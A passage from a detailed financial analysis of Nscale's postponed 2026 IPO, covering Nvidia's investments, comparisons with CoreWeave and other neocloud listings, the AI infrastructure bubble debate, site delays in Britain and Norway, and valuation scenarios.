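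| Nebius | $2 billion (March 2026), added to an earlier stake | – |
| Lambda | Took part in a $480 million round (February 2025) | Agreement to rent 18,000 chips for $1.5 billion (2025) |

The $2 billion in notes is therefore a normal amount for Nvidia, but it is a larger share of Nscale's value than of CoreWeave's. It equals about 14% of Nscale's March valuation and roughly 4% of CoreWeave's value in early 2026.

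The deals with CoreWeave and Lambda are also more circular in one respect, because Nvidia can become the customer. Nvidia pays Lambda to use chips that it previously sold. It also has to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers, which protects CoreWeave's lenders if demand falls. Nscale has no known agreement of either kind. In Texas, Nvidia guarantees the rent on the building but does not promise to replace Microsoft's payments for the chips inside.

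Nvidia has given much larger guarantees elsewhere. In August 2026 OpenAI took a ten-year lease on a planned Ohio data centre with eight gigawatts of computing capacity, and Nvidia guaranteed part of the financing. In *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026), Axios expected the deal to revive fears of a circular bubble.

Nvidia may now become more cautious. On 12 November, the day Nscale amended its prospectus, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive with immediate effect. The Information, cited by Dina, reported that venture investors and founders expect Nvidia to make fewer deals. It also reported that deals at Nscale and Firmus, an Australian neocloud, depend on Nvidia continuing to invest at its recent pace. For Nscale, the most important of these is probably the Monarch guarantee, since lenders may finance a $30 billion building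 on Nvidia's credit that they would not finance on Nscale's.

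## 2025 and 2026: Other AI infrastructure listings and the argument about a bubble

Between 6 October and 6 November 2026, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, the two listed neoclouds most like Nscale, lost about half their value. Less than two weeks later Anthropic, Nscale's largest customer by contract value, raised about $81 billion in the largest IPO on record. Investors still wanted to own AI companies that autumn but had become wary of companies that borrow heavily to build data centres.

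### The companies already listed

CoreWeave joined Nasdaq in March 2025 at $40 a share, below the $47 to $55 it had hoped for, and sold fewer shares than planned. Nvidia ordered $250 million of them. Csquare, a Dallas company with more than 60 data centres, also cut its price in July 2026. It offered shares at $23 to $27 but sold them at $21, raising $300 million less than it had aimed for, according to The Real Deal's *Brookfield-backed CSquare's IPO missed target by $300M* (2026). Its main backer, the investment firm Brookfield, was considering buying some of the shares, according to Reuters' *Brookfield-backed Csquare prices IPO at $21 per share, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

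Nebius is what remained of the parent company of Yandex, the Russian search engine, after it sold its Russian business. Its shares resumed trading on Nasdaq in October 2024. The Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, which buys data centres and rents them out, listed in New York in May 2026.

| Company | Trading since | Raised in IPO | Value at IPO | Recent results | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
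| Nebius | October 2024 (resumed) | – | – | Needs about $2 billion of revenue in the second half of 2026 to meet its forecast | $130.78 on 6 November 2026 |
| CoreWeave | March 2025 | $1.5 billion | About $23 billion | Revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | $40 at IPO; $56.60 around 13 November 2026 |
| Blackstone trust | May 2026 | – | – | Net income of $15.6 million in the third quarter of 2026 | – |
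| Csquare | July 2026 | $1.05 billion | About $3.25 billion | Revenue of $270.5 million in the first quarter of 2026 | $21 at IPO |

Firmus, the Australian neocloud, has also planned a listing. So has Switch, an American data centre operator that left the New York exchange in 2022 when investment funds bought it.

Csquare and the Blackstone trust are poor comparisons for valuing Nscale, because they rent out buildings and their tenants supply the chips. Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes the trust's agreement to buy 75.1% of two campuses from Amazon, which will rent them back. The campuses are worth $5.0 billion together, and the first year's income will be 7% of that, or about $350 million. They have 647 megawatts of power, according to secwatch.observer's *BXDC Q3 net income $15.6M; agrees $5.0B Amazon sale-leaseback* (2026), which works out to a value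 of $7.7 million and first-year income of about $540,000 per megawatt.

Each megawatt of Anthropic's building at Monarch will cost Nscale at least $65 million and earn up to $16.2 million a year. Nscale's return looks much higher, but it is spending most of its money on chips that will age quickly. Amazon will pay for the chips itself at the two campuses, and its first leases run for 12 years, twice as long as Anthropic's contract.

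Csquare also planned to use its IPO money differently, with most of it going to repay debt, including a $734 million credit line and part of about $4.3 billion of notes secured on its assets, according to CFi.CN's *数据中心Csquare拟13.5亿美元IPO* (2026). The company lost $66 million in the first quarter of 2026, almost twice its loss a year earlier.

### Nscale and CoreWeave when they filed

CoreWeave is the closest comparison because it also rents out Nvidia chips and relied on Microsoft when it filed for its IPO in March 2025.

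| | CoreWeave, March 2025 | Nscale, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the last full year | $1.92 billion | $33 million |
| Net loss in the last full year | $863 million | $762 million |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 62% (2024) | 52% (first half of 2026) |
| Chips running | More than 250,000 | About 25,000 |
| Power running | More than 360 MW | 40 to 75 MW (estimate) |
| Power running or under contract | About 1,300 MW | 1,370 MW |
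| Debt | About $8 billion | $137 million in June, $5.5 billion by the end of September |

CoreWeave and Nscale had promised customers almost the same amount of power, but CoreWeave had more than a quarter of it running and Nscale had 3% to 5%. Buyers of CoreWeave's shares could therefore check whether the company was able to build and run large clusters, and at what cost. Buyers of Nscale's shares would have much less evidence of either.

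Nscale's and CoreWeave's net losses are similar, but CoreWeave made an operating profit of $324 million in 2024. Interest and changes in the value of financial instruments turned that into a net loss. Nscale had large revaluations too, but it also had an operating loss of $837.5 million in the first nine months of 2026.

Nscale had less debt than CoreWeave, but more relative to its revenue. At the end of September it owed about eight times its annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with about four times annual revenue for CoreWeave when it filed. Nscale's ratio would fall to about five if its convertible notes turned into shares, so its debt was not unusual for a neocloud. The $35 billion valuation it reportedly wanted was unusual, at more than 200 times its revenue in the year to June. Investors valued CoreWeave at about 12 times its 2024 revenue.

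CoreWeave has also had the kind of delay that Nscale's investors fear. In November 2025 it said that an outside developer had fallen behind on a data centre (Fortune, 2025). CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast by only a few percent, to $5.05–5.15 billion. The customer accepted a later schedule and extended the contract, which kept its full value. That is encouraging for Nscale, but CoreWeave had dozens of other sites earning money while the customer waited. CoreWeave now faces a lawsuit from shareholders who allege that it hid construction delays.

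### How neocloud shares fell

CoreWeave's shares fell 49.9% to $45.89 in the month to 6 November, and Nebius's fell 47.7% to $130.78, according to *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale* (Thoelcke, 2026).

The first concerned debt. According to Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, neocloud shares dropped in mid-October because of worries about CoreWeave's debt, and investors feared that rising interest rates would make it harder to raise money. The yield on some CoreWeave bonds rose above 16%. A bond's yield rises as its price falls, so buyers were demanding that return for the risk of not being repaid.

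At the end of October, investors began to worry about customers as well. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, surprised the market with signals about their spending. Moadel (2026) wrote in *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%* that traders were asking who would pay if the biggest buyers of computing power pulled back.

In the American midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats made gains and voters backed limits on data centres. CoreWeave's bonds reached record lows the next day (Hindustan Times, *CoreWeave bonds hit record lows*, 2026). On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) linked the day's losses to fears that a change of control in Congress would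 slow construction. Eric Weiner, an editor at Bloomberg, pointed instead to the states, saying that companies had planned to build in Texas and Ohio, where the new governors want to stop them.

The elections explain only a small part of CoreWeave's fall, though they got most of the attention. Thoelcke's percentages imply a price of about $92 on 6 October and $61 on 29 October, so two-thirds of the drop came before both the vote and the news from Microsoft and Alphabet. Debt and interest rates better explain most of the fall.

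Limits on building should also hurt some neoclouds more than others. If states block new data centres, CoreWeave's existing ones would become more valuable, which would partly make up for its lost growth. Nscale has little capacity running and wants to build much more in Texas. West Virginia's law protects Monarch from local zoning rules, though the state could change that law.

CoreWeave reported its third-quarter results on 10 November, and its shares rose more than 5% that evening. They had recovered to $56.60 by about 13 November, according to InTickers' *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV) Stock Analysis*. *Nebius-Quartalszahlen* (2026) reported that Nebius shares fell 14% around the company's results on 12 November. On 27 November CoreWeave gave up an early gain of nearly 8% and fell more than 2% because of concern about neoclouds in general, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Reverse Earlier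 Advance, Fall More Than 2%* (2026).

At its share price on 6 November, CoreWeave was worth about $26 billion, based on the share count implied by its loss per share. That was only slightly more than at its IPO, although its quarterly revenue was now nearly twice its revenue for all of 2024. It was also well below the valuation Nscale had sought with less than a twentieth of CoreWeave's revenue.

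### Anthropic's IPO in the same month

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, according to the Associated Press. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in a private funding round in February.

Anthropic rents chips from neoclouds. If companies build too many data centres, chip rents will fall, which would hurt CoreWeave and Nscale but make Anthropic's future contracts cheaper. An investor could reasonably expect AI to be very profitable, but most of the profit to go to model developers.

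Neoclouds and Anthropic also raise money differently. A neocloud borrows to buy chips, so higher interest rates directly reduce its profit, and if it can't refinance its loans, its shareholders may lose everything. Anthropic sold shares, so it owes no interest on that money and never has to repay it. The main worry behind the October fall therefore applied much less to Anthropic.

Timing probably helped too, since the worst of the selling was over by 19 November, but the market was still volatile. Terrats (2026), in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above it. Such a large move in two weeks, without a comparable change in the business, suggests that investors are very unsure what Anthropic is worth.

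The IPO made Anthropic a safer tenant for Nscale, at least for the next few years. But $81 billion covers only about 16% of the $517 billion in computing commitments that Wallstreetcn counted before the listing. Anthropic will have to pay for most of the rest from revenue or new fundraising.

### The case that it is a bubble

People who call AI infrastructure a bubble claim that companies are paying more for data centres and chips than renting them out will ever bring in, and that outside money has so far hidden this. They can still think AI is useful. Investors in British railways lost a great deal of money in the 1840s on lines that passengers went on using for a century. The argument has four parts.

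CoreWeave expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, almost three times its expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). For the whole industry, the consultancy Bain & Company estimated in its *Technology Report 2025* that AI would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to pay for its computing power, and would probably fall $800 billion short.

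Borrowing pays for much of the difference. CoreWeave owed $46.9 billion at the end of September. Its interest for the quarter was $846 million, more than twice its adjusted operating income of $379 million, and its forecasts show interest exceeding that income again in the fourth quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). One analyst Dina quotes called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

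The third part of the bubble argument is that chips lose value faster than their owners admit. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. He estimated that this would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The same error would do more damage at a neocloud, because it has no profitable older business to absorb the loss and has often borrowed against its chips.

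Finally, a few customers provide most of the demand. A single customer accounted for 30% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter and another for 33% of Nebius's, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). Those shares are much lower than in 2025, when Microsoft provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue. But many of the newer customers are AI developers that depend on investors, sometimes including Nvidia, to pay for the computing they rent, and Nvidia's circular deals are part of the same complaint.

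These problems would make one another worse. If an AI developer could not raise money and gave up its chips, the neocloud would have to find new customers for them while other developers were probably giving up chips too. Rents and the resale value of chips would both fall, just when the neocloud needed to refinance loans secured on those chips.

### The case that demand is real

Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, is the most prominent defender of the spending. His company needs investors to believe him, but it has also published a good deal of evidence. CoreWeave (2026) reported in August that demand was accelerating as more kinds of business adopted AI. Its contracted future revenue reached $132.5 billion at the end of September, up from $104 billion in June and just over $55 billion a year earlier (CoreWeave, 2025). Third-quarter revenue rose 168% from a year earlier, so customers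 were paying for capacity as well as reserving it.

The customers' revenue has also risen quickly. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its annual revenue rate was $14 billion, about 14 times the rate at the start of 2025. The trend is less clear at OpenAI, whose growth rate has stopped rising, according to a Fortune headline from December.

Capacity is also scarce. CoreWeave's management said that its prices rose about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper chips, released in 2020 and 2022, rented for 30% to 50% more than in the spring. Global Data Center Hub notes that these were remarks on a call and that no published price index supports them. If they are accurate, they are the best evidence against Burry's argument, because they show that even six-year-old chips still have value and rent for more than they did in the spring.

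Customers are also paying early, which they would have little reason to do if they had plenty of other choices. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over three months, more than $3 billion of it for equipment that is already running. *CoreWeave Has the Backlog Lead, Nebius Has the Leverage Edge* (Sirois, 2026) describes Nebius's customers as paying for its expansion. Nebius had $8 billion in cash when its shares were near their lowest.

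### Where the two sides differ

Much of the disagreement is about timing. The evidence of strong demand comes from 2026, when chips were scarce, while the bubble argument is mostly about the years around 2030, when today's contracts will begin to expire and many more data centres should be open. Global Data Center Hub accepts that demand is strong, but calls part of CoreWeave's improvement "scarcity pricing" and expects it to end when supply catches up. High rents now can make a later glut more likely, because they encourage companies to build more data centres.

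A neocloud with a large backlog may still need more rental income after its contracts end to make a profit, so a backlog is not conclusive evidence against a bubble. Rents for older chips are a more direct test. If they stay high while large amounts of new capacity open in 2027 and 2028, the bubble argument will look much weaker.

The cost of borrowing is a more immediate problem, and lenders seem to trust CoreWeave's customers much more than CoreWeave itself. The company has ruled out issuing more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields. Instead, it is planning a loan tied to particular customer contracts, probably at 7% to 7.5%, about half what its riskier bonds pay.

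The difference in interest rates could decide whether Nscale makes money on Monarch. Ignoring running costs, Anthropic's rent would repay the cost of the building within the contract at 8% interest, but at 16% Nscale would still owe about $6 billion when the contract ended. Nscale therefore needs lenders to treat a loan for Monarch as a loan to Anthropic, even though Anthropic can leave if Nscale finishes late.

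Nscale would also gain less than CoreWeave from the shortage, because Nscale has already fixed the rent on most of the capacity it has promised. CoreWeave has more than 1.7 gigawatts running and can raise its prices whenever a short contract ends.

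## October to December 2026: A cancelled site, lower valuations and the postponement

By mid-October 2026 Microsoft had ended its agreement to rent Nscale's planned data centre at Loughton, in Essex. The Telegraph first reported this on 18 October, at the end of a week in which CoreWeave's shares had fallen 25%. Less than seven weeks later, people familiar with Nscale's plans said the company would postpone the listing until 2027. Price was probably a bigger obstacle than the loss of Loughton, which was too small to cause the delay by itself. Investors reportedly valued Nscale at less than two-thirds of what its management wanted.

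### The plan for Loughton

Nscale and Microsoft announced the Loughton data centre in September 2025, around President Trump's state visit to Britain. Microsoft promised to spend $30 billion in the country by 2028. Some of that would help Nscale build Britain's largest supercomputer, according to Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*. Nscale pledged £2 billion ($2.7 billion) for the site and expected it to create 250 permanent jobs. Its main tenant was to be American, but Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called it the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre" (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup*, 2026).

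The first stage was to have 23,040 chips and 50 megawatts of power, expandable to 90. Nscale expected to open the site in 2026 but later moved the date to 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*.

Nscale may never have stood to make much profit from Loughton. At the rent implied by Microsoft's other orders, the site's chips would have earned about $2.8 billion over the contract, only slightly more than the £2 billion the site was to cost. If that cost included the chips, Nscale would have had almost nothing left for electricity and interest, and any profit would have had to come from later tenants. The terms were better for Nscale if Microsoft was paying for some of the equipment. The BBC's account, which Ingham relays, suggests that it was, since it describes Microsoft as funding the supercomputer.

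### The grid connection and the fuel cells

In July 2026 the Telegraph reported that the site's 90-megawatt grid connection would not be ready for a 2027 opening. Nscale already had planning permission to build, but a large site must also queue for a grid connection, and the connection date can depend on upgrades to lines and substations that it shares with other users.

The network's contracted offers to large electricity users rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, according to figures from the energy regulator Ofgem that Ingham reports. Data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts. Ofgem believes that some of these projects are speculative and are holding places in the queue that others could use.

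On 29 July Ofgem proposed charging large data centres between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. Developers would get the money back once they were connected and lose it if they left the queue early. The developer of a 90-megawatt site like Loughton would pay £21 million to £64 million, or 1% to 3% of the site's planned cost. A developer that meant to build could probably afford that, while one that was only reserving a place in the queue might give it up. Ofgem was still consulting in September 2026, so the charge would come too late to make a 2027 opening possible.

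Nscale looked for an alternative to grid power. According to *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026), it held talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian maker of solid oxide fuel cells. The cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. A data centre can install them on its own land, often much sooner than a network company can build a new line. Bloom declined to comment on the talks.

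Nscale is planning something similar at Monarch, where gas generators will power the whole campus. But gas is plentiful and cheap in West Virginia and much more expensive in Britain, where OpenAI had already paused Stargate UK over energy costs. Fuel cells could have let the site open sooner, but they might have made each hour of computing more expensive. They would also have produced carbon dioxide, which could make it harder for a tenant like Microsoft to meet its emissions targets.

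A long delay could also have cost Nscale money directly. Pratty notes that data centre companies sometimes have to compensate customers when they miss an agreed date. Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* that the expected wait had grown to years by early October.

### Microsoft leaves

According to the Telegraph, grid officials had told Nscale not to expect power at Loughton until the 2030s, and Microsoft had recently terminated its agreement. KSL's *Microsoft pulls out of UK data center deal with Nscale, Telegraph reports* notes that the newspaper gave no reason for Microsoft's decision. Microsoft declined to comment to the BBC but confirmed the withdrawal to the news agency AFP on 19 October, saying that "this decision relates to a single site" and that it remained committed to its partnership with Nscale.

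Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said its other contracts were unaffected. It said it was still committed to Loughton and was exploring other sources of power and other sites in Britain. Nscale apparently still had no firm alternative three months after the first reports of the Bloom talks.

The grid delay is the obvious explanation for Microsoft's exit, since Microsoft wanted chips in early 2027 and the building would not have power until the 2030s. Microsoft may have had other reasons too. It had already dropped out of Monarch that year and, if Reuters is right, turned down the Texas expansion.

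Nscale's claim about its other contracts is believable because Microsoft's remaining orders are for sites in Norway, Portugal and Texas. A person familiar with the matter told AFP that Loughton was only a small part of Microsoft's agreements. The $2.8 billion estimate supports this.

Nscale may have benefited financially in the short term, because it no longer has to find most of the £2 billion soon, while it also needs far more money for Monarch. The published statements do not mention compensation by either side, so it is unclear whether Nscale had to pay to end the agreement.

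Microsoft's withdrawal means Loughton now has no known tenant, as well as no power. Microsoft was the site's only publicly announced customer, according to Collins (2026), in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*. The news that Nscale's largest paying customer had left a delayed site came a month after the public filing, when the company was trying to persuade investors that it could turn signed contracts into working data centres.

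### Problems in Norway

Nscale's first site, the Glomfjord data centre, was also delayed and, in mid-October, was six months behind schedule, with 6.4 of its planned 30 megawatts running, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina (2026) in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*. EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) reports that the site's customer is ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.

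The most detailed account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the trade publication DCD, and ServerNews, a Russian technology site, summarises it. A transformer fire in December 2025 destroyed electrical equipment, but temporary generators kept the cooling system running. The cooling system also leaked, and repairs took a few weeks. The sources said neither problem caused much delay, and attributed more of it to slow construction and restrictions by local authorities. Nscale has since moored a floating hotel nearby so that builders can live closer to the site.

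Nscale's contracts generally include delivery milestones and penalties for delay, according to EconoTimes. DCD's sources said Nscale had warned the customer early and paid no penalty at Glomfjord.

The delay still cost Nscale revenue. Microsoft's October 2025 order implies rent of about $9 million to $11 million per megawatt a year. If ByteDance pays a similar rate, the missing 23.6 megawatts would have brought in $105 million to $130 million in six months. That is more than a third of Nscale's revenue from all customers in the first nine months of 2026.

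A six-month delay is not unusual in this industry. According to Pratty, the research firm Sightline Climate found that 26% of data centre capacity ran late in 2025 and estimated that 30% to 50% could be late in 2026. But Glomfjord should have been one of Nscale's easier projects. The site already had hydropower and used prefabricated units, while Anthropic's much larger building at Monarch needs a new gas power station.

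Nscale's prospectus lists five working data centres with a combined capacity of 55 megawatts, according to ServerNews. Nscale has another 12 sites in development or under construction.

Norway requires data centres above two megawatts to study how they could use their waste heat, and to get the study approved before construction starts. On 29 September 2026 the energy regulator NVE said that Nscale had begun building a data centre for Microsoft in Narvik without submitting a study, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026). NVE had already raised the matter during the summer. It now gave Nscale until 15 November to submit the study and threatened a fine if it did not.

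Inga Nordberg, a director at NVE, called the omission serious and a breach of the energy law. The practical risk was small, because Nscale could fix the problem by completing a study and NVE was not threatening to stop construction. But the mistake was easy to avoid, and it reflects poorly on a company that has promised to manage much harder permits in several countries at once.

Wheatley reported in October that Microsoft's other sites were believed to be on track. If the Texas timetable had moved from 2026 to 2027, as reported, work there was on track only for the later date.

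### From $14.6 billion to $35 billion

Nscale published one valuation in 2026, the $14.6 billion from its March funding round. Every later figure comes from unnamed people or from journalists who did not give a source.

When Bloomberg reported on 21 August that Nscale wanted to raise up to $3 billion, its sources did not say what valuation the company was seeking, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (2026). They said the details could still change, according to PYMNTS's *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). By the autumn, after Anthropic had signed, The Information and others were reporting a target valuation of $35 billion.

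The $35 billion valuation was 2.4 times the one in March, but slightly lower relative to Nscale's contracts. In March, investors valued the company at about 38 cents for each dollar of contracts it had held at the end of 2025. At $35 billion, they would have valued it at 34 cents for each dollar it held at the end of August. So someone who thought the March valuation was fair could argue that $35 billion was fair too, if the new contracts were as good as the old ones.

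Nscale's management had hoped for a valuation of more than $30 billion, but investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion, according to East Money's account of a 3 December news report. The investors' range is about 15 to 18 cents for each dollar of contracts in the November filing, and is close to the $16 billion that Cape Fear Advisors had calculated for Nscale's contracted business.

### Whether $16 billion to $19 billion would be a gain

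These figures are above the March valuation, but Nscale's earlier shareholders could still lose money at these valuations. The convertible notes sold since March would convert at a 15% discount into shares worth almost $4 billion at the IPO price, and Nscale also wants to sell up to $3 billion of new shares.

The reports do not say which of these shares the suggested valuation covers. The table shows the value that would be left for the shares that existed before the notes, and compares it with $14.6 billion.

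| The valuation covers | At $16 billion | At $19 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier shares only | $16.0 billion (+10%) | $19.0 billion (+30%) |
| Earlier shares and converted notes | $12.0 billion (−17%) | $15.0 billion (+3%) |
| Earlier shares, converted notes and new IPO shares | $9.0 billion (−38%) | $12.0 billion (−17%) |

A reported IPO valuation often includes all three. If this one did, investors who bought in March would face a loss at either price. Any shares Nscale has issued since March to pay for acquisitions would make their position worse.

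### How investors value a neocloud

Investors often value an established company at a multiple of its profit. Nscale makes no profit, so they have to base its valuation on its revenue, contracts or what its sites might earn once finished. A comparison with CoreWeave shows how much the valuation depends on which of these they use.

Revenue is the easiest to check. Because neoclouds borrow so much, investors usually add a company's debt to the value of its shares before comparing the total with revenue. They also subtract cash, but this comparison does not. On 6 November CoreWeave's shares were worth about $26 billion and it owed $46.9 billion, for a total of about $73 billion, or five times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

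If the notes Nscale had issued by the end of September converted into shares, it would still owe about $3.2 billion. At a valuation of $17.5 billion, the middle of the range investors suggested, its shares and debt together would come to 31 times its annualised revenue. At CoreWeave's multiple, Nscale's shares would be worth almost nothing. Much of the valuation investors suggested therefore still depended on sites that Nscale has yet to open.

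An investor can value those sites by estimating Nscale's annual revenue once they are running, applying CoreWeave's multiple to it, and subtracting the debt Nscale would owe by then. On the assumptions used earlier, revenue would reach $13.4 billion a year in 2028 if Texas, Narvik and Anthropic's building all opened on time. Finishing them would cost about $45 billion, with at least $30 billion for Anthropic's building and roughly $15 billion for the other two, assuming they cost as much per megawatt as the Madison project. If Nscale borrowed the full cost and used its present cash for operating losses and interest during construction, it would owe about $48 billion, including its existing loans.

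The answer depends heavily on the day's price for CoreWeave's shares.

| | 6 October | 6 November | About 13 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's share price | About $92 | $45.89 | $56.60 |
| CoreWeave's shares and debt, $ billion | 99 | 73 | 79 |
| Multiple of annualised revenue | 6.8 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Nscale's business in 2028 at that multiple, $ billion | 91 | 67 | 72 |
| Nscale's debt, $ billion | −48 | −48 | −48 |
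| **Left for Nscale's shareholders, $ billion** | **43** | **19** | **24** |

At the start of October this method could have justified a valuation above $35 billion. A month later it gave $19 billion, and the only input that had changed was CoreWeave's share price. The combined value of CoreWeave's shares and debt fell by about a quarter, but the estimated value of Nscale's shares fell by more than half because the $48 billion Nscale would owe stayed the same.

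These are also values for the start of 2028. An investor who wanted a 20% return for waiting a year would pay about $16 billion today for shares worth $19 billion then. The inputs are rough, so it is partly luck that the results match the range investors suggested. But the results show how management could value the company at more than $30 billion while investors offered little more than half that, without either side misreading the contracts.

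The same calculation shows why construction delays worry investors. If all three sites opened a year late, interest at 8% would add almost $4 billion to the debt, and shareholders would have to wait another year. That would make the shares worth about $10.5 billion today at the November multiple.

CoreWeave's multiple may be wrong for Nscale. Nscale's chips would be newer in 2028, and most of its rent would come from contracts with several years left. But investors would normally pay a higher multiple for CoreWeave because of its record of running large clusters.

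### How the date moved

Nscale has not announced a listing date. The expected one has moved repeatedly in the press.

| Date in 2026 | Expected listing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | As soon as September | Unnamed sources |
| 18 September | No date given | Public prospectus |
| 18 October | As soon as October | Press report |
| 10 November | Perhaps not until 2027 | The Telegraph |
| 12 November | No date, price range or number of shares | Amended prospectus |
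| 3 December | First quarter of 2027, most likely March | People familiar with the plans |

On 10 November the Telegraph reported that Nscale's executives were considering whether to pause the listing until the following year. Reuters repeated the story but could not immediately verify it (Coglianese, 2026, *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*).

Two days later Nscale amended its prospectus, keeping its application up to date. EconoTimes reports that the price range and the number of shares were still blank. A company close to selling shares would normally have filled in both, so the amendment was consistent with the Telegraph's report, though it did not confirm it.

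Nscale's June accounts were also about to become too old for a new listing. Accounts can generally be no more than about four and a half months old, so these could be used only until mid-November. To list in December, Nscale would have needed to replace its estimates for the quarter to September with full accounts, set a price range and find time for a roadshow.

The people who described the March plan in early December said the date could still change, or even be moved earlier, according to East Money. The accounting rules make both March and an earlier date plausible. Nscale could use accounts running to September until about mid-February. After that it would need audited results for all of 2026, which companies often take until March to finish.

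As of 6 December, Nscale's shares had no offer price, first trading day or market price. The "$35 billion listing" in headlines refers to a target described by unnamed people.

### Explanations for the delay

East Money attributes the postponement to wavering confidence in AI infrastructure and to obstacles at Nscale's sites in Britain, Norway and elsewhere. Neither of its two accounts quotes Nscale, so these reasons do not come from the company.

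Investor confidence probably mattered more than Loughton or Glomfjord. Loughton was less than 3% of Nscale's contracts and Glomfjord is about 2% of its capacity, while CoreWeave and Nebius had lost about half their value in a month. Other companies were also struggling to sell shares. ServerNews reported that the Australian neocloud Firmus gave up its IPO in October and blamed volatile markets, though Dina reported that it had failed to win enough support.

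Nscale could have accepted a lower price, as CoreWeave and Csquare did when they listed, but its existing owners would have kept a smaller share of the company. Raising $3 billion at a valuation of $35 billion before the sale would have given new investors about 8% of Nscale, compared with 14% to 16% at a valuation of $16 billion to $19 billion. If management thought the low price was temporary, it had good reason to wait.

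Waiting is risky because the financing deadline in Anthropic's contract still applies. A few months' delay could give Nscale better results to show investors, such as more of Glomfjord running or a full quarter's revenue from the contracts that became active in the autumn. But in that time another site could also fall behind schedule, or CoreWeave's shares could fall further.

Inside the company, the most visible effect so far is on Osofsky's hiring slowdown, which will last at least three months longer if the listing moves from December to March. East Money does not say which jobs the slowdown affects. Slower hiring in head-office departments would do little harm, but fewer engineers and site managers could delay some of the 12 data centres that Nscale has yet to finish.
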